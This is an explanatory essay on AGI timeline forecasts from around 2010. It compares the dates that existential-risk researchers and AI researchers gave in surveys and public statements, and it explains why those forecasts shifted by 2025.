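# AGI timelines since 2010: what existential-risk researchers and AI researchers expected, and why their forecasts changed

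## The claim, the two groups and the terms needed to test it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level, most often the level at which it can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans do. AI at that level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though many writers prefer "human-level AI". Such forecasts are about as old as the field. In 1965, according to the wiki *Timeline of AI timelines*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. For decades afterwards, few people made forecasts about AGI. By 2025 the heads of leading AI companies were making them publicly, and some predicted AGI within a year or two.

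In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described how this had changed the vocabulary. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, she recalled, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start immediately because it might take decades. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing pointed to very advanced AI any time soon, say in the next 30 years, so preparing would waste effort. Toner wrote that it then took strong evidence to argue that human-level AI might arrive before 2050. The argument in one 2016 post for a more than 10% chance of this by 2036 ran to 8,500 words.

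The terms have since changed meaning, and timelines once called short are now called long. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord summarised Toner's argument, noting that short timelines now mean something like the next five years, while many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Toner wrote in the subtitle of the original piece that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring".

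Toner did not sort the debaters by profession. A bolder version of the history does, and it contains two claims. The first is that dates people called short in 2025, roughly the early 2030s, were ordinary around 2010 among researchers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The second is that the same dates shocked AI researchers. Either claim could be true without the other. Existential-risk researchers may have favoured later dates than people now remember, and AI researchers may have been indifferent to early dates rather than shocked by them.

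The argument had not ended by 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AGI could come as early as 2026, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of reaching human-level AI just by scaling up language models. Most academics in the field appeared to side with LeCun. But LeCun was objecting to a method and gave no date, so someone could agree with him and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

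### The two groups in 2010

Few people were paid to research existential risk in 2010. Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. Around 2010, the institute was turning towards AI. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

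The other organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit that wanted to make sure the first AGI would be safe. Karnofsky (2011), interviewing its staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded four full-time employees, a handful of fellows who received room, board and at most a small stipend, and spending of about $500,000 a year. According to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's study of its tax filings, the institute founded the forum LessWrong in 2009 and had run the Singularity Summit, a public conference, since 2006. LessWrong had grown out of a group blog that the Oxford institute helped to start, so the two organisations shared an audience. The forum's *2011 Survey Results* cover 1,090 respondents, of whom at least 519 posted there. By head count, most of this group was therefore an online readership. When someone says that existential-risk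 researchers expected AGI by a certain year, it matters whether they mean the dozen or so people on salaries and stipends or the thousand survey respondents.

AI researchers, the people who publish technical work in AI or machine learning, were a much larger group. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2010 Venue Overview* lists 1,219 papers submitted that year to a single machine learning conference, most often from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and two University of California campuses. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* puts participation in the large AI conferences at 27,396 in 2018, after average growth of 21% a year since 2011. That implies roughly 7,000 in 2011, a figure that counts people twice if they attended two conferences. No one could speak for a group that large, and the views of a few famous sceptics tell us little about what its members believed.

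Some people belonged to both groups. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, was also the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2009. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new, spoke at the Oxford conference of January 2011. Singularity Institute staff were preparing papers for that year's AGI conference. Much of this overlap was in a small subfield whose researchers openly aimed at AGI, while most AI researchers worked on narrower problems.

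The overlap makes the old surveys harder to interpret, because several of them took place at these same meetings. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* warns that a number of the groups surveyed over the years probably contained too many people who expected human-level AI soon. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from the group they are taken to represent. The problem persists. One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had become short only among people in tech circles, and mentioned a room of computational physicists who had recently laughed at the suggestion that AI might soon replace them. This is a single anecdote about people who belong to neither group, but it shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked.

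Outside the overlap, the two groups had little contact. GiveWell (2010) thought it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, and Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute that the better-known people who ought to be able to judge its arguments mostly seemed to ignore them. Both remarks fit the second claim loosely at best, because they describe how people received an argument about danger, and someone can dismiss the danger without having any date for AGI in mind.

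### What a timeline contains

A full AGI timeline spreads probability over all future years, so a forecaster who names only one year leaves out most of the forecast. The timeline can be written as a curve F, where F(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. The median year is the year in which F reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% years are the years in which it reaches those values. The forecaster considers it 80% likely that AGI will arrive between the 10% year and the 90% year.

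Ord's example is the curve of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure in the short-timelines camp, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median year is 2030, the 10% year is 2027, and the 90% year is somewhere after 2050. Nearly all such curves have a long right tail, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. This tail makes the median later than the peak. Ord's own curve, for AI powerful enough to take over the world and to double the pace of scientific progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

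In a survey, "median year" has a slightly different meaning, the middle of all the respondents' 50% years. Half of the respondents put their own 50% year at that point or later, some of them much later.

The year by which someone gives AGI a 10% chance can be decades before the year by which they give it a 50% chance, so it is a serious mistake to compare one with the other. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* reports that at the Oxford conference of January 2011, the median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 2050 for a 50% chance. Two people with exactly those beliefs could still argue, one saying that AGI might arrive by 2028 and the other that 2050 was more realistic. The same confusion can distort comparisons over time. Expectations seem hardly to have moved in fifteen years if Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is compared with the 2028 from 2011, but they seem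 to have moved two decades earlier if it is compared with the 2050. Even the second comparison is between a group of people and one man known for early dates.

The mistake is easy to make because different people have reasons to quote different parts of the curve. People worried about catastrophe look at the early end. The essay *AGI x-risk timelines* argues that the deadline for being prepared should be the 10% year, not the median, just as a town below a volcano plans its evacuation before an eruption is as likely as not. The 2016 post that Toner mentions also defended a 10% claim. More conservative commentators tend to talk about the most likely decade. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. If so, the years that existential-risk researchers and AI researchers quoted in 2010 will make the two groups look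 further apart than they were. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says another common error is to forecast very different things under the same name, as often happens with "AGI".

### Date and distance

Toner's labels refer to the number of years between the forecast and the event, while the claim about 2010 concerns dates. Someone who keeps predicting the same date can therefore move from one label to another as time passes.

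| Forecast year | Distance in 2010 | Distance in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 years | 5 years |
| 2035 | 25 years | 10 years |
| 2045 | 35 years | 20 years |

Under the old usage, 2030 was at the outer edge of "short" in 2010, when it was 20 years away. By 2025 it was only five years away. A forecast of 2045 was a long timeline in 2010, but by 2025 that year was 20 years away, which the old usage would have counted as short. Ord nevertheless gives a 2045 forecast as his example of a long timeline in 2025. It comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, and is his median year for the full automation of remote work.

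So the passage of time explains part of the alarm of 2025, even if no one changed their forecast. Someone who kept predicting AGI in 2030 would have sounded calm in 2010, when that was twenty years away, and urgent in 2025, when it was five.

A forecaster whose median date for AGI stays the same for years may still have learned something in between. Suppose that in 2010 a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If 2025 ends without AGI, the forecaster must rule out the years that have passed and spread the remaining 80% over the future. Half of that 80% is 40%, so the new median falls where the original cumulative probability reached 20% + 40% = 60%, which is some time after 2030. A forecaster who still gives 2030 as the median at the end of 2025 must therefore have seen something that made them expect AGI sooner. Finding the same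 dates in documents from 2010 and 2025 therefore does not settle whether anyone's expectations changed.

### Prior, evidence and update

Two neighbours are each expecting a parcel from the same courier. One thinks there is a 50% chance that it comes today. The other has had bad luck with this courier and says 10%. Each neighbour's prior is the probability they hold before the next piece of evidence, together with the assumptions behind it. Then both tracking pages change to "out for delivery". Suppose this message is nine times as likely on a day when the parcel comes as on a day when it doesn't. Each neighbour should then multiply their odds by nine. The first goes from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a 90% chance, and the second goes from 1:9 to 1:1, which is 50%. Each of these changes is an update. Both neighbours read the message correctly, but they still disagree because their priors were different.

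Suppose a pollster surveys the street at nine and again at noon, and gets much higher numbers the second time. The tracking message may have raised them. But the pollster may instead have asked the pessimistic neighbour in the morning and the optimistic one at noon, or asked first whether the parcel would reach the house and later only whether it would reach the town. Either change would have raised the numbers even if nobody had changed their mind.

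There are three main explanations for why AGI timelines changed. The first is that AI systems did things few people had expected so soon, which led forecasters of every kind to revise their dates. The second is that the two groups started from different assumptions. On this account, existential-risk researchers in 2010 already expected AGI within a few decades, for instance because they thought it would follow from cheap computing power, while AI researchers started with later dates and needed far more evidence to reach the same forecast. The third is that the surveys of 2010 and those of the 2020s reached different people and often asked them a different question, so some of the apparent change may come from differences between the surveys. All three explanations can be partly true, and the dispute is over how much of the change each accounts for.

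## What existential-risk researchers expected around 2010

Several polls, essays and forum surveys from about 2007 to 2013 mostly suggest that existential-risk researchers' median forecasts for AGI were later than the early 2030s. If so, these researchers have changed their minds since 2010, as other people have. If their medians were already in the early 2030s, their forecasts have hardly moved, and the history is mostly one of other people moving towards their view.

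### The Oxford conference of January 2011

The most useful record is a survey from the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported on 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is close to what most people now mean by AGI. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, and they could also answer "never".

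| | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year for a 10% chance | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two of the 35 implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible. Three more implied that it had between a 50% and a 90% chance of ever existing. (The summary by AI Impacts gives 2015 as the first quartile for the 10% year, but in the original report 2015 is the earliest answer.)

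The claim about 2010 depends on the 50% years. Their first quartile was 2040, so at least three quarters of the people who gave a date chose 2040 or later. The earliest answer was 2030, the same as Kokotajlo's median. A median of 2032 would have been among the most optimistic there.

However, half of the respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and three quarters thought so by 2030. A straight line between the median 10% and 50% years gives a chance of about 19% by 2033. This is only a rough guide, since it joins group medians, not one person's answers. Still, it suggests that a typical respondent thought arrival by the early 2030s was unlikely but well worth planning for.

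Not all of these people studied existential risk. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from other fields, including neuroscience, physics, literature and business. Most had thought about the subject before, and the average self-rating was close to "minor research focus / sustained study". Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the group was small and self-selected, and that some people had come in groups whose members probably shared views. A conference on the effects of AI also tends to attract people who expect those effects soon, so a more representative sample would probably have given even later dates.

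It is less clear whether the professions disagreed about dates. In *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), wrote that there were no real differences between the answers of philosophers, AI people and other academics. However, the group comparisons listed in the full report cover who would build human-level AI, its consequences and how closely it would resemble a brain, but not when it would arrive. With six or eight people in a group, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

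On the same form, respondents named a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Many answers involved animals, such as a computer emulation of a dog's or a monkey's brain. Others included an AI at the level of a toddler, a victory in an Oxford Union-style debate, and an AI as good as a human AI researcher. None mentioned a system that had learned from huge quantities of text. Of the 32 people who said what the first human-level AI would be like, 8 expected something very close to a biological brain, 12 something inspired by the brain and 12 something completely artificial. A month before IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the respondents' median estimate of its chances was 64.5%.

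### The people trying to build AGI

Early dates were more common among people who were trying to build AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants in AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research, but they were not typical AI researchers. Ben Goertzel himself belonged to both of the groups this report compares.

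AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports participants' median years for a machine that could pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The medians were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When participants asked what the question meant, the organisers told them to imagine an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, since a chatbot might get through the short version by trickery. But a machine that could chat convincingly for an hour might still be unable to do most people's jobs, so the 2040 figure refers to an easier milestone than the 2050 figure from Oxford.

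The forecast dates depended heavily on the milestone. The same participants' median year for a 50% chance of success was 2030 for an AI that could do the work of a third-grade schoolchild, and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality science. The science milestone is closer to the Oxford definition, and on that comparison the two groups' medians are only five years apart.

Some participants at AGI-09 did have central estimates before 2030. In a 2010 post also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blogger read the article's main chart as showing that 42% of the participants, or about nine people, expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years. The selection effect probably applies here too, since people rarely devote their careers to something they expect to fail.

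The participants also did not think money would help much. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, they moved their dates by only a few years. (A typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms.) Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and several thought so much money would slow the work by drawing scholars into administration. Anyone who held that view in 2009 had little reason to forecast earlier dates, even if they expected a spending boom.

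In an earlier and much larger poll, the futurist Bruce Klein asked online in 2007 when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and received 888 replies. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as unspecified "friends". According to a footnote in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Klein was at the Singularity Institute and at Novamente, Goertzel's AGI company, so many of the friends were probably enthusiasts. About half answered with a date before 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom, who thought AI optimists dominated the poll, put its median somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Since about half of the answers fell after 2050, the median was probably near the later end of that range.

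### Public predictions

The early 2030s appear as a central estimate in public predictions. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, commissioned two researchers to collect published predictions about AI, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala then analysed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version, in which the number of predictions of human-level AI was cut from 95 to 65 by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years.

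For each statement, AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which the speaker implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. These were the medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Who made the prediction | Number of people | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The method can record dates later than people actually expected. If someone said that AI would obviously exist before the year 3000, the entry would be 3000, even if that person expected it in 2040. The groups are also small, and none corresponds to existential-risk researchers, some of whom would count as futurists and some as "others".

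AI Impacts expected people with something exciting to say or a strong agenda to be overrepresented among those who make public predictions. It tested this by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. For example, the median date in AGI researchers' public statements was 2033, while a survey at the AGI-09 conference gave 2040 for passing the Turing test. AI Impacts put the typical gap at around a decade. Books and conference talks from around 2010 therefore tend to give earlier dates than most of their audience believed.

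In the collection, forecasters' ages had almost no correlation with how long they expected to wait for AI (r = -0.017). This counts against a popular explanation for early dates, that forecasters predicted AI just in time to save them from dying of old age, because older forecasters would then have predicted shorter waits. Apart from six very optimistic forecasts made before 1980, predicted waits were similar before and after 2000, with a median of about 30 years, which counted from 2010 gives a date of about 2040.

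### The LessWrong surveys

LessWrong readers, the largest group, gave the latest dates. Their median year for the Singularity was 2067 in the forum's 2009 survey, 2080 in the *2011 Survey Results* (with quartiles of 2050 and 2150), and 2089 in 2013, after the organisers removed joke answers. The median moved 22 years later between 2009 and 2013, while the forum was publishing a great deal about the dangers of AI.

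These figures need adjusting before they are compared with the Oxford survey. "Singularity" usually means a period of runaway change caused by machines smarter than humans, which could come well after the first human-level AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known predictor of the Singularity, expected machines to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045. Subtracting the same 16 years from the 2011 median gives 2064, which is still later than the Oxford median. The early surveys also did not specify whether respondents should assume that a Singularity would happen. Respondents who allowed for the possibility that it would never happen would have given later years than those who ignored that possibility.

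It is hard to tell whether the regulars became more doubtful, because the 2011 survey had more than six times as many respondents as the 2009 one, and newcomers alone could have changed the median. In support of this explanation, respondents with stronger ties to the forum, measured by their time there, their reading of its core essays and their standing with other users, gave earlier dates for the Singularity. But most answers to the other questions in 2011 were within one or two percentage points of those from 2009, which would be odd if the newcomers thought very differently. The organisers also tested whether an earlier question that mentioned the year 2100 had nudged people towards late dates. They changed the question order after 104 responses and found no significant difference.

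LessWrong readers were 27 years old on average, and only 43 of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 worked in AI. Only 16.5% named unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than the 17.8% who named an engineered pandemic. Their dates therefore cannot be treated as those of the Singularity Institute's staff, whose closest readers seem to have expected AI somewhat sooner. But at least three quarters of those who gave a year in 2011 chose 2050 or later, which suggests that not everyone in this circle assumed AI would arrive in the 2030s.

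### What the leading figures wrote

Nick Bostrom's 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* presented the case for believing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. The argument relied on estimates of the brain's computing power and on the falling price of hardware. Some readers took the 2033 date as his forecast, but in a March 2008 postscript Bostrom clarified that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by then. He added that people should still take the possibility seriously.

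Anders Sandberg's best-known work on the subject at the time was about a different route to human-level AI, scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), he and Bostrom concluded that this should be possible for a human brain before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough, and for simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The expectation that animals would come first may help explain why so many people at the Oxford conference chose an emulated animal as their warning sign.

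Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Singularity Institute, once gave much earlier dates than any of these. As a young man he wrote that he would like the Singularity to occur in 2005, and that he might be able to achieve this with $100 million a year. He later told readers to treat everything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name. By about 2010 he preferred to spread his probability over a wide range of years rather than name one. One LessWrong member recalled him saying that he divided his planning about equally between a Singularity before 2040 and one after it, though the member was unsure of the exact year. If the recollection is right, Yudkowsky's median was about a decade earlier than the Oxford one, but later than the early 2030s.

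The institute made weaker claims in its more formal writing. Luke Muehlhauser, its director from late 2011, and Anna Salamon argued in the chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They listed things that might delay it, such as an end to the steady improvement of computer chips, and things that might speed it up, such as better algorithms and larger datasets, but they did not settle on a median year. In an article on when AI would arrive, MIRI repeated their warning that anyone's gut feeling about the date was probably wrong. It also cited Armstrong and Sotala's argument that experts answer such questions badly because they get no feedback on their forecasts. In 2013 Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident either that AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100.

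Some forum participants were more sceptical. One contributor put the median for roughly human-level AI near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe intervened. This contributor argued that hardware progress would probably slow, that earlier forecasts based on hardware had failed, and that the rate of improvement in areas such as speech and vision suggested decades more work.

A few people had central estimates around 2030, most notably Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who expected roughly human-level AI in the late 2020s. But Kurzweil was a futurist and Legg was building AGI, and their dates are closer to what futurists and AGI researchers said in public than to the Oxford attendees' written answers.

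### How normal the early dates were

Existential-risk researchers were certainly familiar with AGI dates in the early 2030s, and none of them would have lost standing by discussing one. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) presented the AGI-09 results in an academic journal as an expert assessment. In their magazine version the year before, Goertzel and colleagues declared that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner". They based this on polls of people who had mostly chosen to take an interest in AGI, and even those polls pointed to the middle of the century as the likely time. Their claim seems fair as a description of their own circle, but the polls prove little about the wider public.

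Most existential-risk researchers did not believe that AGI would probably arrive by 2030. On the Oxford forms, the typical respondent gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2030, the date that matters most for being prepared, and a 50% chance by 2050.

Around the start of 2011, a LessWrong contributor complained that there was still no representative poll of experts, only surveys of people who already believed in AI. The contributor was willing to bet that a representative group would put the chance of human-level AI by 2045 between 5% and 50%.

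## What AI researchers expected around 2010, and how they received early dates

No poll from these years reached a representative group of AI researchers. The closest was a 2013 survey of the field's most-cited authors, in which a typical respondent gave human-level AI a roughly 40% chance of arriving by 2045. By those figures, the LessWrong contributor would have won the bet, and people with that belief should not have been shocked by a date in the early 2030s. Yet many AI researchers publicly treated AGI as an embarrassing subject, and some of the few who set out to build it remember others thinking they were crazy.

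### The Dartmouth vote of 2006

The latest dates come from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that established AI as a field. The audience included every living participant in the original workshop, many prominent AI researchers and a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the American military research agency. They answered multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the results, but Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence.

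| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Only nine of the 123 voters (7%) expected this by 2031. Of the polls from the period, this one most strongly supports the claim that AI researchers would have found such a date far-fetched.

The wording probably made the answers more pessimistic, however. "Every other aspect of human intelligence", a phrase from the proposal for the original workshop, sets a very high bar. Someone could believe that machines would eventually do every job and still vote "never" because they doubted that a machine could have a sense of humour. On the same day, the organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Only 14% of 110 voters said "never",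 about a third of the share for the first question, and 46% expected it within 50 years. Knowing how to build something is easier than building it, but that hardly explains such a large difference. Many of the "never" votes on the first question were probably a reaction to its wording.

### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom then ran their own poll, sending a short questionnaire to about 550 people. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Assuming that science continued without major disruption, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or ticked "never".

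| Group | People asked | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
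| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These medians are from the original paper. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors, but those are the figures for all four groups combined. Someone seems to have copied them into the wrong row, which makes the most-cited authors' 50% date look ten years earlier than it was.

The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors are the best guide to the AI profession, because neither group had chosen to attend a conference on AGI or the philosophy of AI. Both groups gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance, the same as attendees at the 2011 existential-risk conference in Oxford. The Oxford survey used a stricter definition, "virtually all cognitive tasks" rather than most professions, so AI researchers might have given later dates under that definition. A rough straight-line estimate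 puts the chance by 2033 at about 24% for the most-cited authors and 27% for the Greek researchers, compared with 19% for the Oxford attendees.

The combined median of 2040 is a poor guide to what the profession expected, because 72 of the 170 replies came from attendees of the AGI conferences. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 46% of those attendees chose whole brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did.

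Only seven people ticked "never" for a 50% chance, but about 18% of respondents, or some 30 people, answered another question by saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Some of them may have left the dates blank, in which case the medians omit some of the firmest sceptics among those who replied.

A few months before the most-cited authors answered, Carl Shulman, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, had predicted a sharper divide. In a LessWrong comment under ahartell's *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (22 January 2013), he wrote that people who expected AGI before the middle of the century were mainly in "groups selected for AGI enthusiasm", and less in the broader AI community. Shulman was the forum sceptic with the late-century median, so he was not trying to make early dates look respectable. Yudkowsky was astonished and asked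 for the exact figure, and Shulman gave 2083.

The poll supports part of the comment. People at the AGI conferences did give dates about ten years earlier. But around half of the most-cited authors who answered chose 2050 or earlier for a 50% chance, so the view was common among them too.

### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member with the username XiXiDu, got earlier dates from interviews he conducted by email. Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020) places the interviews between 2011 and 2013. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, the median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

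The median of 2035 is close to the dates under debate in 2025, but it comes from only 20 of the 37 people interviewed, because the others did not give all three years. The question also leaves out much human work. A machine could match people at mathematics and programming and still be a bad nurse or negotiator. Many of the interviewees were AGI enthusiasts, though perhaps fewer than their reputation suggests. AI Impacts says elsewhere that around half worked on AGI, but it classifies the 27 people with usable predictions as 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three others.

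Not everyone who gave no date was a sceptic. Hector Levesque, who worked on how machines represent knowledge, told Kruel that he had no idea when human-level AI would arrive and that such predictions were tough to make. Peter Bentley of University College London objected to the question itself because he thought "human-level intelligence" meant very little. A median can't include either answer, but only Bentley's amounts to rejecting the subject.

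### Hanson's question about the past

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, described asking researchers about progress already made. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability in AI and asked people with twenty years in the field what share of the distance to human ability their area had covered in that time. They said about 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years, he asked other researchers the same question as he met them.

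The answers can be turned into dates with one division. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/*f* years, and 20/*f* − 20 of them are still to come. These are the answers Hanson collected from named researchers in 2012 and 2013:

| Researcher | Area | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
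| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | None |

Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the method to all the answers up to 2017 and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. Mitchell's 2012 answer implies the same year.

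None of the roughly fifteen respondents named a date, so 2392 shouldn't be read as a forecast that any of them held. The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant pace and that human-level AI won't arrive until the typical subfield reaches human level. The respondents' percentages are also only impressions, because "distance" has no unit. When the 2016 ESPAI asked machine learning researchers a similar question, their answers implied a wait of only 36 years, although the answers from the eight people with at least two decades in their area implied 142.

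Still, the gap between 2050 and 2392 affects how much weight the 2050 date deserves. For an area that was 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 2012 to get there by 2050, it would have to progress about five to ten times as fast, on average, as it had over the previous two decades. Hanson asked different people from Müller and Bostrom, so it's possible that nobody held both views. But if two reasonable questions to the same profession can produce answers more than three centuries apart, many AI researchers probably had no settled forecast, and the date they gave on a questionnaire may have been the first they had written down.

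### The people who did not reply

Some of those who thought HLMI absurd surely deleted Müller and Bostrom's email. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, instead wrote back: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that anyone discussing imminent superintelligence was ignoring the failure of all work in AI.

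To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails pressing 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them most-cited authors and 11 from the philosophy conference. Three answered. The one from the philosophy conference gave later dates than that group's medians. The two most-cited authors gave much earlier dates, and the years by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving averaged 2025. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that people who had not replied expected HLMI later, though they admitted that the sample was too small to be confident.

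It was also the wrong sample for the purpose, because 25 of the 28 ignored a personal appeal as well, and anyone who found the question ridiculous is likely to be among them. About 15 of the 100 most-cited authors are known to have put a 50% chance at 2050 or earlier. The true share could be anywhere from about 15%, if all 71 who did not reply would have chosen later dates, to about 86%, if they would all have chosen 2050 or earlier. The range is even wider for the Greek association, where nine in ten did not reply.

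The Dartmouth vote is some evidence that the majority who did not respond were more sceptical. Voting there took only the press of a button, so people with little interest in forecasting were more likely to take part, and 41% of voters said "never". In the email poll, 4% said "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance, and 16.5% when asked for the year with a 90% chance. Different definitions must explain some of this gap, but nobody can say how much. The median forecast for the whole profession was probably later than 2050, but these polls cannot show by how many years.

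### What the profession said in public

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. The panel met in California in February 2009. That August its co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), summarised the discussions in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

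The panel was sceptical of a "coming singularity", of machines escaping human control on a large scale, and of an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman attributed public concern to futurists, novels and films, and said that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

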